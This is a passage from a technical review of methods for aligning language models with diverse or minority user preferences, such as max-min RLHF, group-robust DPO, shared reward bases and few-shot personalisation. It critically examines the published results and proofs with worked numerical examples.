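| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, training with a single reward model left every minority group with a win rate below 50%, meaning that GPT-4, judging on the minority's behalf, preferred the original model's answers more often. Max-min training gave group P1B a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 45.1% with the single reward model, with no measurable loss for the majority.

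This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. The paper reports only one max-min result for each pair of groups, and its description of the data suggests that those runs used evenly split raters. If so, the fair baseline is the single reward model at 1:1, and the gains for the B groups shrink from between 10 and 15 percentage points to 8, 2 and 3. With 50 prompts and one judgment on each, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. All three gains are positive, but they are small, and none comes from a group that was rare in the data.

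The max-min algorithm may also misjudge which group is served worst, because it compares average scores from different reward models, and preference data determine each model's scores only up to an added constant. Suppose the policy averages 2.0 under group A's model and 1.5 under group B's, so training favours B. Adding 1 to every score in B's model would make A the worst-served group without changing any predicted vote. A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the reference model's average score, which cancels the constant. Training would then favour the group that has gained least, even if the reference model already served that group well.

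### Reweighting groups inside DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO. Their method assumes that the developer already knows each rater's group. It adds the group's name to the prompt, then minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

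where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ are positive or zero and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weights that maximise the sum put everything on the group with the highest loss.

Training moves the weights gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison at random and multiplies the weight of the group it came from by

$$\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

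where $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison, $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from that group. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, then updates the policy in proportion to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. A group with 1% of the data comes up once in a hundred steps, but each of its comparisons counts a hundred times as much. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With $\eta = 0.01$, the second group's weight will typically be about 62% after 100 steps. The price is instability, because a few unusual votes from a small group can move the policy a long way.

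Because the prompt names the group, the policy can give each group its own best response. Ramesh and colleagues show that the ideal policy is then the same with or without the worst-group objective. The weights still matter in practice because all the groups share one model's parameters and training is limited.

The first test of the method used 300 artificial comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size worked nearly as well as the method's adaptive weights. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, the adaptive weights did clearly better, because weighting by size doesn't account for difficulty.

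The researchers then used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country contributed between 309 and 712 questions. Adding reweighting to the training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country. The smallest country still supplied 12% of the data, so none was rare. Size was not the main problem either, since training raised the weights of the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, the fifth was Japan, which had the most data.

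A group can also have a high loss because its votes are split, even when the model predicts them as well as possible. If the members of one group choose the same response 95% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.20 on their votes. If another group splits 60 to 40, the lowest possible loss is 0.67. The algorithm would keep raising the weight of the split group, although nothing remains to learn from it. Ramesh and colleagues offer a version that trades worst-group loss against average loss, which would limit this effect, but they leave how to set the trade-off to future work.

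### When the minority is small

The GPT-2 experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which produced film reviews that were both positive and short, had a minority of 20%. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated that set-up with smaller minorities. The minority's score fell as its share fell, and max-min training served the two groups about equally well only once the minority's share reached about 20%. This is probably because a small group's reward model learns from few comparisons, so the policy is trained on an inaccurate reward.

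Their remedy assumes that groups have some preferences in common. Separate reward models would each have to learn from scratch that correct answers beat wrong ones. Mukherjee and colleagues instead write the reward for group $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \psi(x,y),\; B\,w_u \rangle$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of $d$ features that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and $B$ is a table with $d$ rows and $K$ columns. Each column describes a trait, perhaps brevity or politeness. Every group's comparisons help fit $B$, but each group has its own $K$ weights on the traits, $w_u$. In the theory, these weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. GPT-2 produces 768 features, so fitting a separate reward model for a group means estimating 768 numbers. With two traits and a $B$ that is already accurate, it means estimating only the balance between the traits, which is one number.

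After fitting the rewards, the method trains the policy with the max-min objective. The published algorithm also subtracts an uncertainty penalty, which discourages the policy from writing answers unlike the ones raters compared.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews from IMDb. In this version, the majority cared only about brevity, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The researchers gave both methods the group label for each comparison. "Win rate" is the percentage of responses that rated higher on the minority's score than those of an ideal policy trained on the true rewards.

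| Minority share | Minority score, max-min | Minority score, shared layer | Minority win rate, max-min | Minority win rate, shared layer | Majority score, max-min | Majority score, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.4 | 25.3 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24.0 | 31.5 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
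| Ideal policy | 0.808 | 0.808 | | | 0.848 | 0.848 |

The shared layer raised the minority's score at every share. At a 1% share, it closed a little under half of the gap between 0.590 and the ideal score of 0.808. The majority did better too, which suggests that optimizing for an inaccurate minority reward had been hurting both groups.

However, the shared layer mainly improved brevity, which both groups wanted, and did little for positive sentiment, which only the minority wanted. The majority's score measures brevity alone, so if the minority's score measures brevity the same way, subtraction shows how positive the reviews were. At a 1% minority share, positive sentiment rose only from about 0.65 to 0.68, while brevity rose from 0.445 to 0.693 and accounted for about three quarters of the minority's improvement. At a 20% share, positive sentiment fell slightly, from about 0.74 to 0.71.

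The second test used a small model built for mathematics and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and detailed, step-by-step "Socratic" reasoning for the minority, so the groups wanted nearly opposite things.

| Minority share | Minority score, max-min | Minority score, shared layer | Minority win rate, max-min | Minority win rate, shared layer | Majority score, max-min | Majority score, shared layer |
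|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9 | 29.7 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9 | 25.3 | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4 | 28.9 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5 | 24.9 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Ideal policy | 0.415 | 0.415 | | | 0.784 | 0.784 |

Sharing more than doubled the minority's score at 5%, from 0.137 to 0.288, but lowered it at 15% and 20%. At 15%, separate models were better for both groups. This pattern makes sense if a group with enough data does better with its own reward model, which isn't limited to 16 shared traits.

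The results are also erratic. With separate reward models, the minority did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, and with the shared layer its score mostly declined as its data grew. The paper's reported margins of error are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. The advantage of sharing below 10% is large enough to take seriously, but the exact point where it disappears isn't reliable.

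Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a smaller test on dialogue, where the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. The majority had the lower score, so max-min training should have protected it. But with a 1% minority, the shared layer lowered the majority's score from −0.119 to −0.329 compared with separate reward models, while raising the minority's from −0.038 to 0.017. The majority's win rate against the ideal policy still rose slightly, from 41% to 43%.

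### What if a group supplies no comparisons?

Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in every group's reward shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, $N$, rather than the group's own contribution, $N_u$. Their bound is the same as the earlier square-root bound for a group fitted alone, up to constants and a small extra term, but with $N$ in place of the group's own number of comparisons.

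The bound can't be right as stated, because it would apply even to a group that supplied no comparisons. Suppose the shared layer has learned two traits perfectly from the majority's data, one for tables and one for plain paragraphs. If no screen-reader user has supplied a comparison, the training loss doesn't contain their weights, so every way of weighting the two traits for them fits the data equally well. The bound would still guarantee them an accurate reward, and the guarantee would improve as the majority supplied more comparisons.

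The mistake is in how the proof handles the groups' errors. The argument limits the squared error averaged over all comparisons, in which each group counts in proportion to its share $\eta_u$:

$$\sum_u \eta_u\, e_u^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2$$

where $e_u$ is the error for group $u$ and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows. The proof then treats the error as if it were the same for every group, which gives $e_u \le \varepsilon$. The average only supports $e_u \le \varepsilon/\sqrt{\eta_u}$. For a group with 1% of the data this is ten times larger, and for a group with no data it is no limit at all.

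A more plausible estimate has two parts, an error in the shared layer that depends on everyone's comparisons and an error in the group's weights that depends on its own. Ignoring constants, it looks like

$$e_u \approx \sqrt{\frac{dK}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{N_u}}$$

With 768 features, two traits, and 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 come from the group, this gives 0.17, while a separate reward model would have an error of about $\sqrt{768/1000} = 0.88$. Sharing can help a great deal, but only if the shared layer contains the trait that the minority cares about. If nobody else's votes depend on tables, the layer can learn about tables only from the screen-reader users' comparisons, and most of the benefit disappears. The film review results fit this explanation, since only the minority cared about positive sentiment and sentiment hardly improved.

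Another of the paper's theorems concerns how much data the method needs to identify the worst-served group. It relies on the claim that this is the group whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. Shifting the scores is a problem for this claim too, because adding 1 to all of a group's scores can change which group has the lowest score without changing the group's ideal policy or its entropy.

### Spotting a group from the pattern of disagreement

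Fitting reward models isn't the only way to find groups. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, look directly at which raters agree with one another. They record each vote as +1 or −1 and calculate how strongly every pair of raters' votes vary together. From the resulting table they extract the pattern that explains most of the agreement, known as the leading eigenvector, which gives each rater $i$ a weight $v_i$. Raters who usually side with the majority get large positive weights. The pooled label for pair $k$ is then the weighted vote

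$$\hat y_k = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i\, f_i(k)\Big)$$

where $f_i(k)$ is rater $i$'s vote. In simulations with 7 to 15 raters, this matched the true labels better than a plain majority vote in about 90% of crowds, because it discounts careless raters.

The same weights can reveal a minority. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 raters who watched a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to run forwards and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights of the four had the opposite sign from those of the other eleven.

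With 150 raters, split 110 to 40, the researchers fitted bell curves to the weights. They set the number of curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a better fit but penalizes each extra curve. This correctly gave two curves. When they then pooled votes separately within each inferred group, the labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

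After further training, the robot could run and jump at once, and the two groups no longer disagreed about which behavior was better. The weights then merged into one cluster. This is hardly a failure, since the groups had no conflict over the behaviors they were shown, but a developer can miss a group if the responses she shows don't reveal how its preferences differ.

The minority made up 27% of raters in both tests, which is far from rare. Every rater also had to judge every pair, which rarely happens in real preference datasets. A weight near zero is ambiguous because the rater could want something unrelated to the majority's goal or could be voting at random. One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether members of the inferred group agree with each other, as people with a shared preference should and careless raters would not.

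Agreement among the group's members doesn't prove that they are sincere. Earlier researchers developed this analysis partly to detect cartels, small groups of raters who coordinate to push the result away from the truth. A cartel and a minority with an unusual need produce the same pattern of votes, so before protecting a group the algorithm finds, a developer has to look at what its members are asking for.

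### Letting small groups borrow labels

When each rater has judged different items, a small group's reward model can easily overfit by learning chance patterns in a few people's votes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PREC. It first trains a shared component on everyone's recordings of robot movement, without ratings. It then uses "good" or "bad" labels to fit a small reward model for each group on top of that component, and assigns users to groups much as *MaxMin-RLHF* does.

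The difference is in how a group's reward model is refitted. Users assigned to the group count with weight 1, and everyone else counts with a small weight $\nu$, called the leak. If a group temporarily shrinks to two or three people, the other users' labels keep its reward model from becoming extreme. Kim and colleagues prove that each round of this procedure improves a single overall objective or leaves it unchanged. They report that the procedure grouped users more accurately than the alternatives in simulated tests with four kinds of robot. They also report that, when labels were sparse and noisy, it served users better than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each person.

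The leak helps a small group that agrees with its neighbours, but it harms one that is permanently small and disagrees with everyone else. Suppose 10 screen-reader users share a dataset with 990 other people, and everyone judges the same number of pairs. With $\nu = 0.01$, the other people's labels together weigh 9.9, almost as much as the group's own 10. In the example of tables and plain paragraphs, the group's model would learn that its members prefer plain paragraphs 63% of the time instead of 95%. With $\nu = 0.05$ the figure falls to 41%, so the model would favour tables.

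### Do the groups fit the people?

Group Robust Preference Optimization requires someone to supply the group labels. Demographic categories such as country or age are the easiest to collect, but they can be a poor guide to an individual's preferences. In the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the preferred answer for each country was the most common one there. If 45% of a country's respondents choose one option and the rest are split among others, this rule gives the other 55% an answer they didn't choose, and protecting the worst-served country would not help them.

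A label can also correlate with a need without identifying who has it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of raters over 70 use a screen reader and hardly any younger raters do. If screen-reader users choose plain paragraphs over tables 95% of the time and other raters do so 30% of the time, the over-70s as a whole would choose plain paragraphs 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36.5% of the time. A reward model for that age group would still favour tables, and its average score wouldn't show that it was wrong for most screen-reader users.

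Grouping raters by their votes avoids this problem but requires the developer to choose the number of groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* used two groups because its simulation contained two. Kim and colleagues leave the number to whoever deploys the robots, noting that US regulators require evidence of safety for medical exoskeletons, so a company may be able to afford to validate only a few policies. That is a sensible reason to limit the number of groups, but it is unrelated to how many kinds of user exist.

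If the number of groups is too low, a very small group is merged into a larger one, even when its preference is far stronger than any other rater's. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge 10 pairs of answers that differ in their use of tables and 10 that differ in length. Ten of the raters use screen readers. The other 990 have only mild preferences about length, with half choosing the longer answer 60% of the time and half choosing it 40%.

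The developer fits two reward models and keeps whichever grouping of users makes the recorded votes most probable. The usual measure of fit is log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the models give to the votes. Giving the screen-reader users their own model improves this sum by about 95 over a single model, while splitting everyone else by their taste in length improves it by about 199. The best-fitting pair of models therefore separates users by a slight difference in taste and divides the screen-reader users between the two groups. There are 10 screen-reader users, and there would need to be about 21 before giving them their own model became the better choice.

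A third reward model would solve the problem in this example. But real majorities also differ over tone, detail, humour and politics, so an extra model may capture one of those differences instead of the minority's preferences. Adding more groups also leaves fewer comparisons for each and makes it more likely that one consists mostly of careless raters. That would be a serious problem for max-min training, because no policy can satisfy people who vote at random, and their group could remain the worst served however long training continued.

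If the developer already knows that some raters use screen readers, she can ask raters whether they do and train a separate reward model for those who say yes. That model doesn't also have to fit the other raters' preferences, but the ten people still have to supply enough comparisons to train it.

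## Can one user's preferences be learned from a few examples?

A single user will rarely supply enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. But a developer can use everyone's comparisons to learn a reward basis, a small set of scoring functions, and then estimate only how much weight a new user gives each one. A handful of comparisons can be enough for that, if the functions capture what that user cares about. In tests on real people's votes, the best recent methods beat an unpersonalised reward model by only one or two percentage points, and several others do worse than that model.

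The score of a response for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, b_k(x,y)$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_K$ are the shared basis functions and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that user $u$ puts on function $k$. For a new user, the developer freezes the functions and fits only the $K$ weights. Barreto and colleagues, who call the functions reward features, note that this leaves a simple classification problem.

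If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, an assistant that gives everyone the same answer satisfies at most 51% of them. An assistant that knows which kind of user is asking could satisfy them all. This knowledge doesn't help when all users prefer the same answer.

### A small case

Suppose the basis has three functions, which score brevity, friendliness and plain layout, and a typical user weights them 1, 1 and 0. A screen-reader user compares three pairs of answers. Each number below is the score of the answer she chose minus the score of the one she rejected.

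| Her choice | Brevity | Friendliness | Plain layout | Predicted chance of this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long plain answer over a short table | −1 | 0 | +1 | 27% |
| A curt plain answer over a friendly one full of emoji | 0 | −1 | +1 | 27% |
| A short plain answer over a long plain one | +1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |

Write $d$ for the list of differences in one row. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights to

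$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \eta \sum_{d} \big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\, d$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The more a choice surprises the model, the more it moves the weights. With $\eta = 1$, the weight on brevity becomes 1 − 0.73 + 0.27 = 0.54, the weight on friendliness becomes 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the weight on plain layout becomes 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46.

If she then had to choose between a long, curt, plain answer and a short, friendly table, the model with typical weights would predict a 12% chance that she would choose the plain answer. After three comparisons, it predicts a 66% chance.

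Taking many more steps would be a mistake because the weights would grow without limit. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 already rank all three pairs correctly, and doubling them fits the votes even better. Methods prevent this growth by stopping early, penalising large weights or forcing the weights to add up to 1.

### Different ways to represent a user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, don't use a weighted sum. In variational preference learning (VPL), a neural network called an encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons, $C_u$, and produces a probability distribution $q$ over a list of numbers, $z$, that describes her. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

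$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)}\big[\log P(\text{her votes} \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards descriptions that predict her votes. The second keeps each description close to a common starting distribution, $p(z)$, so that the encoder doesn't overfit to a few comparisons. The encoder processes a new user's comparisons in one pass, without any fitting. Because it outputs a distribution, the developer can also see how uncertain the description is and use that to choose the next question.

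Poddar and colleagues found that score scales can vary widely between users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them, so they bounded the scores. If the few comparisons available reveal little about each user, VPL's encoder can also do well on the second term by giving everyone nearly the same description. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) list this "posterior collapse" among VPL's faults in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*.

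Three methods from 2025, LoRe, PReF and PAL, are closer to the formula at the start of this section. LoRe treats preferences as a table of scores, with a row for each user and a column for each response. It assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a mixture of a few shared rows, and learns those shared rows along with each user's weights. PReF starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table, and penalises large weights. PAL represents each user as an ideal point in a space of preferences and builds that point by blending a fixed number of prototypes.

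### Learning where to start

In the small case, one step worked well partly because the starting weights were sensible. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting point directly. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), rehearses adaptation on many users:

1. For each training user, take one gradient step from the shared starting weights, using 10% of her comparisons.
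2. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict her other comparisons.
3. Change the starting weights and the basis functions to reduce that loss, then repeat with other users.

A new user then gets the same short adjustment from the trained starting point.

Some users still have a high loss after the adjustment. To keep training from neglecting them, Cai and colleagues multiply each user's loss $L_u$ by

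$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that separates hard users from easy ones and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. They call this the robust personalization objective. In the main experiments, the developer treats half the users in each batch as hard, sets $\gamma$ to 0.5 and trains on two users at a time. If their losses are 0.4 and 0.9 and the threshold lies halfway between, the multipliers are 0.38 and 0.62. The emphasis is therefore mild, and a "hard" user is only the harder of two people drawn at random.

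### Keeping track of doubt

Variational reward factorization (VRF), the method of Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with an explicit basis. The encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, in a space where nearby points stand for similar tastes. The method merges them into one curve for the user:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}, \qquad s_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

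Comparisons that the encoder processes with more confidence count for more. Each basis function has its own bell curve in the same space as the user's, and the closer the two curves are, the larger the user's weight on that function. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

The reward model also becomes less confident when the basis functions disagree. For a pair of responses, let $m$ be the weighted average of the functions' score gaps and $v$ their weighted variance. The predicted chance that the first response wins is

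$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

If a user puts equal weight on two functions with gaps of 3 and −1, then $m = 1$ and $v = 4$. An ordinary reward model with a gap of 1 would predict 73%, and this one predicts 65%.

However, $s_u$ measures less than Lee and colleagues claim. They want it to be high both for users with few comparisons and for users whose tastes vary, but its formula doesn't include the means. Two comparisons with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5 give an $s_u$ of about 0.35, and so do two comparisons with identical means and the same standard deviations. A user who contradicts herself therefore gets no higher an $s_u$ than a consistent user with as many comparisons, unless the encoder gives her individual comparisons larger standard deviations.

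### How much does it help a new user?

Both teams tested on PRISM, in which people from many countries rated several models' replies in conversation, and on TL;DR, in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned the basis from half the users and treated the other half as new. PRISM has about six conversations per user, and each new TL;DR user supplied 50 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also tested on PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users, with nine comparisons from each new user.

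The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. Each training user in TL;DR supplied 150 comparisons. The two studies built on different language models, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | PRISM, MRM study | TL;DR, MRM study | PRISM, VRF study | TL;DR, VRF study | PersonalLLM, VRF study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
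| VPL | 64.0 | 67.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 86.9 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 89.3 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.8 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 88.6 |
| The study's own method | 64.9 | 69.5 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 95.1 |

VPL scored below the unpersonalised model in all five columns, and PAL and LoRe each did so in three. Poddar and colleagues had reported that VPL beat existing approaches by 10 to 25%, but their language tasks involved users with conflicting preferences, who have the most to gain from personalisation. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the low scores for older methods are somewhat suspect, although two separate teams found them.

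MRM's gains are 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on TL;DR. Cai and colleagues report somewhat larger gains for a version built on a newer base model, which scores 65.2% on PRISM. The figures in the table are the fairer comparison because most of the other methods used the older base model.

PReF shows that a method can fit the users it trained on but fail on new ones. On PersonalLLM, it predicted 94.4% of choices for training users, who had 45 comparisons each, but only 81.1% for new users, who had nine. The unpersonalised model would have been more accurate for those new users by more than nine percentage points.

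VRF's large gain on PersonalLLM depends on how diverse the users are. For new users, it is 4.6 points in the most diverse population but only 1.8 in the least diverse. PersonalLLM also suits VRF unusually well because its simulated users have almost exactly the form that VRF assumes. Each is a weighted mixture of the same ten scoring models, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In the most diverse population, nearly every user follows just one of the ten models, so each type makes up about a tenth of the population and none of the new users is rare.

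VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated than the unpersonalised model's in some tests. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 0.027 for VRF and 0.084 for the unpersonalised model. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user, VRF's gap was slightly larger, at 0.122 compared with 0.116.

Cai and colleagues tested only how well their model predicts choices. Lee and colleagues also tested reply selection. GPT-5 mini wrote eight candidate replies to each PRISM query, and each reward model picked one. GPT-5.1 then read a profile of the user and judged whether that pick was better than the unpersonalised model's. VRF won most often, but the paper gives win rates only relative to the lowest result, so the size of the benefit isn't clear.

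### The worst-served users

Cai and colleagues also report a tail score, which is the reward model's average accuracy on the tenth of users it predicts worst. On PRISM, the tail score was 37.9% with the robust objective, for both training users and new users. Without that objective, it was 37.5% for training users and 37.2% for new users. These differences are smaller than the variation between random splits of the users. The rehearsal made a larger difference, since training each user's weights independently gave a tail score of about 36%.

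The method's score of 37.9% for the lowest-scoring tenth of PRISM users is worse than guessing, but this may be due to luck. Lee and colleagues had about nine test pairs per user. If every user had nine pairs, and the reward model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. So we can't tell from this score whether some users are harder to serve than others, and a method could help the users who are truly badly served without changing the score much.

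TL;DR has well over a thousand test pairs per user, which removes most of the chance variation in each user's score. MRM did better for the worst-served users there too, but the dataset has only 40 users, so the worst tenth is four people.

When Cai and colleagues concentrated training on the 10% of users with the highest loss in each batch, instead of the top 20% or 50%, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-served users. A user's loss can be high because their preferences are unusual or because their votes are inconsistent, and the objective gives both cases the same extra weight.

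### Preferences outside the basis

So far, the basis has included a function for plain layout, which the screen-reader user prefers. If it included only brevity and friendliness, two equally short and equally friendly answers would get equal scores under any weights, even if one used a table. The model would give her a 50% chance of choosing either, and a thousand more comparisons would not change that. Her preference would lie outside the span of the basis, which is the set of all reward functions that some choice of weights can produce.

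The same gradient step also wrongly lowers her weight on brevity to 0.54 and on friendliness to 0.27, because the model now treats her first two choices as votes for a longer answer and a less friendly one. An assistant trained on these scores would put less weight on being brief and warm with her, and would keep using tables.

VRF narrows the possibilities further by restricting the weights so that each user's score is a weighted average of the basis functions. If every function scores the table above the plain answer, the model cannot represent a user who prefers the plain answer. With negative weights, it could at least represent a user whose preferences reverse a function that others follow.

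Barreto and colleagues write that reward features can adapt to an individual even if her preferences are not reflected in the training data. This holds when her preferences are a new combination of features the model has already learned. For example, the three-function basis would still fit someone who wants brief, unfriendly, plain answers, even if no one in the training data wanted that combination.

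Whether the basis includes a rare preference depends on how strong and common the other preferences are. Suppose 1% of users put a weight of 3 on plain layout and the rest put none, while half of all users mildly like long answers (a weight of 0.4) and half mildly dislike them (−0.4). Averaged over users, the squared weight is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 for layout and 0.16 for length. If the responses vary equally in both respects, a singular value decomposition that can keep only one more pattern will keep length and drop layout. Something similar happened with Mukherjee and colleagues' shared layer, which hardly improved the one trait that only the minority wanted.

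A developer who chooses the number of basis functions by average accuracy won't notice the loss. Cai and colleagues used two and found that adding more brought no real improvement. With two functions, users differ mainly in how they balance one against the other. Lee and colleagues got the best results with 8 functions on two datasets and 12 on PRISM. Suppose another function would raise accuracy for 1% of users from 50% to 95% on the tenth of their comparisons where layout matters. Overall accuracy would rise by only 0.01 × 0.1 × 45 = 0.045 percentage points. Results in both studies vary from run to run by several times that much.

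VRF's measure of uncertainty also doesn't flag a user who matches none of the known tastes. A user's weights depend only on the differences between their squared distances to the basis functions, so squared distances of 5.1 and 5.5 give the same weights as 0.1 and 0.5. The distances might serve as a warning, but training penalises the encoder for placing anyone far from the known tastes.

### Can a basis fit unusual preferences?

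A preference that the general reward model gets wrong is a better test than a new user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* comes closest to this test. Its reward model has 20 "experts", which serve as basis functions, and a router, a small network that sets their weights for each prompt. The researchers trained the model on a general set of 700,000 comparisons and froze the experts. They then retrained only the router on 50 comparisons that all favoured one quality, such as humour.

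Standard training tends to produce experts that are nearly identical. Near-copies add little to the basis, because a mixture of two identical functions is the same function. The researchers therefore added penalties that push the router to use few experts per prompt and spread the work across all of them, and that push the experts' score gaps to be uncorrelated. In an earlier test with five experts, the average correlation between experts fell from 0.59 to 0.01.

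The table shows the percentage of choices that the model with distinct experts predicted correctly before and after the 50 comparisons, for four of the seven qualities.

| Preferred quality | One ordinary reward model | Distinct experts, before | Distinct experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity and originality | 18.5 | 29.2 | 60.2 |
| Humour and entertainment | 30.2 | 29.8 | 80.6 |
| User friendliness | 39.3 | 40.5 | 55.1 |
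| Scientific rigour | 76.2 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| All seven qualities | 45.2 | 46.3 | 72.1 |

The ordinary reward model favored the less creative response more than four times out of five, so general training had taught it the opposite of this preference. Fifty comparisons were enough to reverse this. The average gain was 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the same architecture with overlapping experts. The penalties reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons by about one point.

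These results show that a basis can hold preferences that its default weights oppose, but not that it can hold rare ones. The researchers chose the seven of 40 qualities that had the most examples, and a general dataset contains plenty of jokes and stories for an expert to learn from. Each set of 50 comparisons also consistently favoured a single quality, which few people would do. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, who mix several standards, the gain was only 2.5 points, and with overlapping experts the predictions were slightly worse than with no adaptation.

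### Giving a user something of her own

If the shared basis lacks what a user needs, the developer can give her a private addition. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, do this for a related task, in which a language model predicts how a person will answer new survey questions from 20 to 40 of her earlier answers. For each weight matrix in the model, the personal version is

$$W_u = W_{\text{shared}} + s\,U C_u V^\top + f_u\, g_u^\top$$

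Here $W_{\text{shared}}$ is the matrix after training on everyone, $U$ and $V$ hold the main directions in which that training changed it, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The small matrix $C_u$ reweights and mixes the shared directions for each user, much as weights do in a reward basis, but it can't add a new direction. The last term adds one user-specific direction, defined by the vectors $f_u$ and $g_u$.

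Li and colleagues compared versions with and without the private direction on six datasets and two language models. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, usually by less than two points. A second score, which averages over the possible answers to a question so that rare answers count as much as common ones, rose in all 12. In one survey about families, it rose from 0.28 to 0.38. This is modest evidence that the shared directions missed something about uncommon answers, although people who give a rare answer to one question aren't necessarily unusual in general.

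In a model whose matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, adding a private direction for one user means estimating 8,192 numbers per matrix from a few dozen answers. A shared basis makes learning from a few examples possible by ruling out most of the preferences a user might have, and each private direction reduces that advantage.

Personal parameters didn't always beat shared ones. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the best personalised version of one model reached 46% accuracy, while an unpersonalised training method reached 56%. With the other model, the version with a completely separate set of adjustments for each person scored 37.0%, slightly below the basic shared version's 37.9%.

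### Unusual or careless?

Before adding anything for a user, a developer needs to know that the basis can't represent that user's preferences. Poor predictions alone don't show this. On pairs that differ only in layout, a basis without a layout function gives every user a 50% chance of choosing either one, so it predicts the screen-reader user's votes no better than those of someone who picks at random.

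Repeated questions can distinguish a steady minority from error, so they help here too. Suppose the developer asks about each of ten pairs twice and looks for users who give the same answer both times on at least nine. About 76% of people who choose plain paragraphs 95% of the time would pass, compared with 1% of people who choose at random. The developer would then have to read the answers these users chose to find out what the basis is missing.

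## Whom should a limited budget of human feedback go to?

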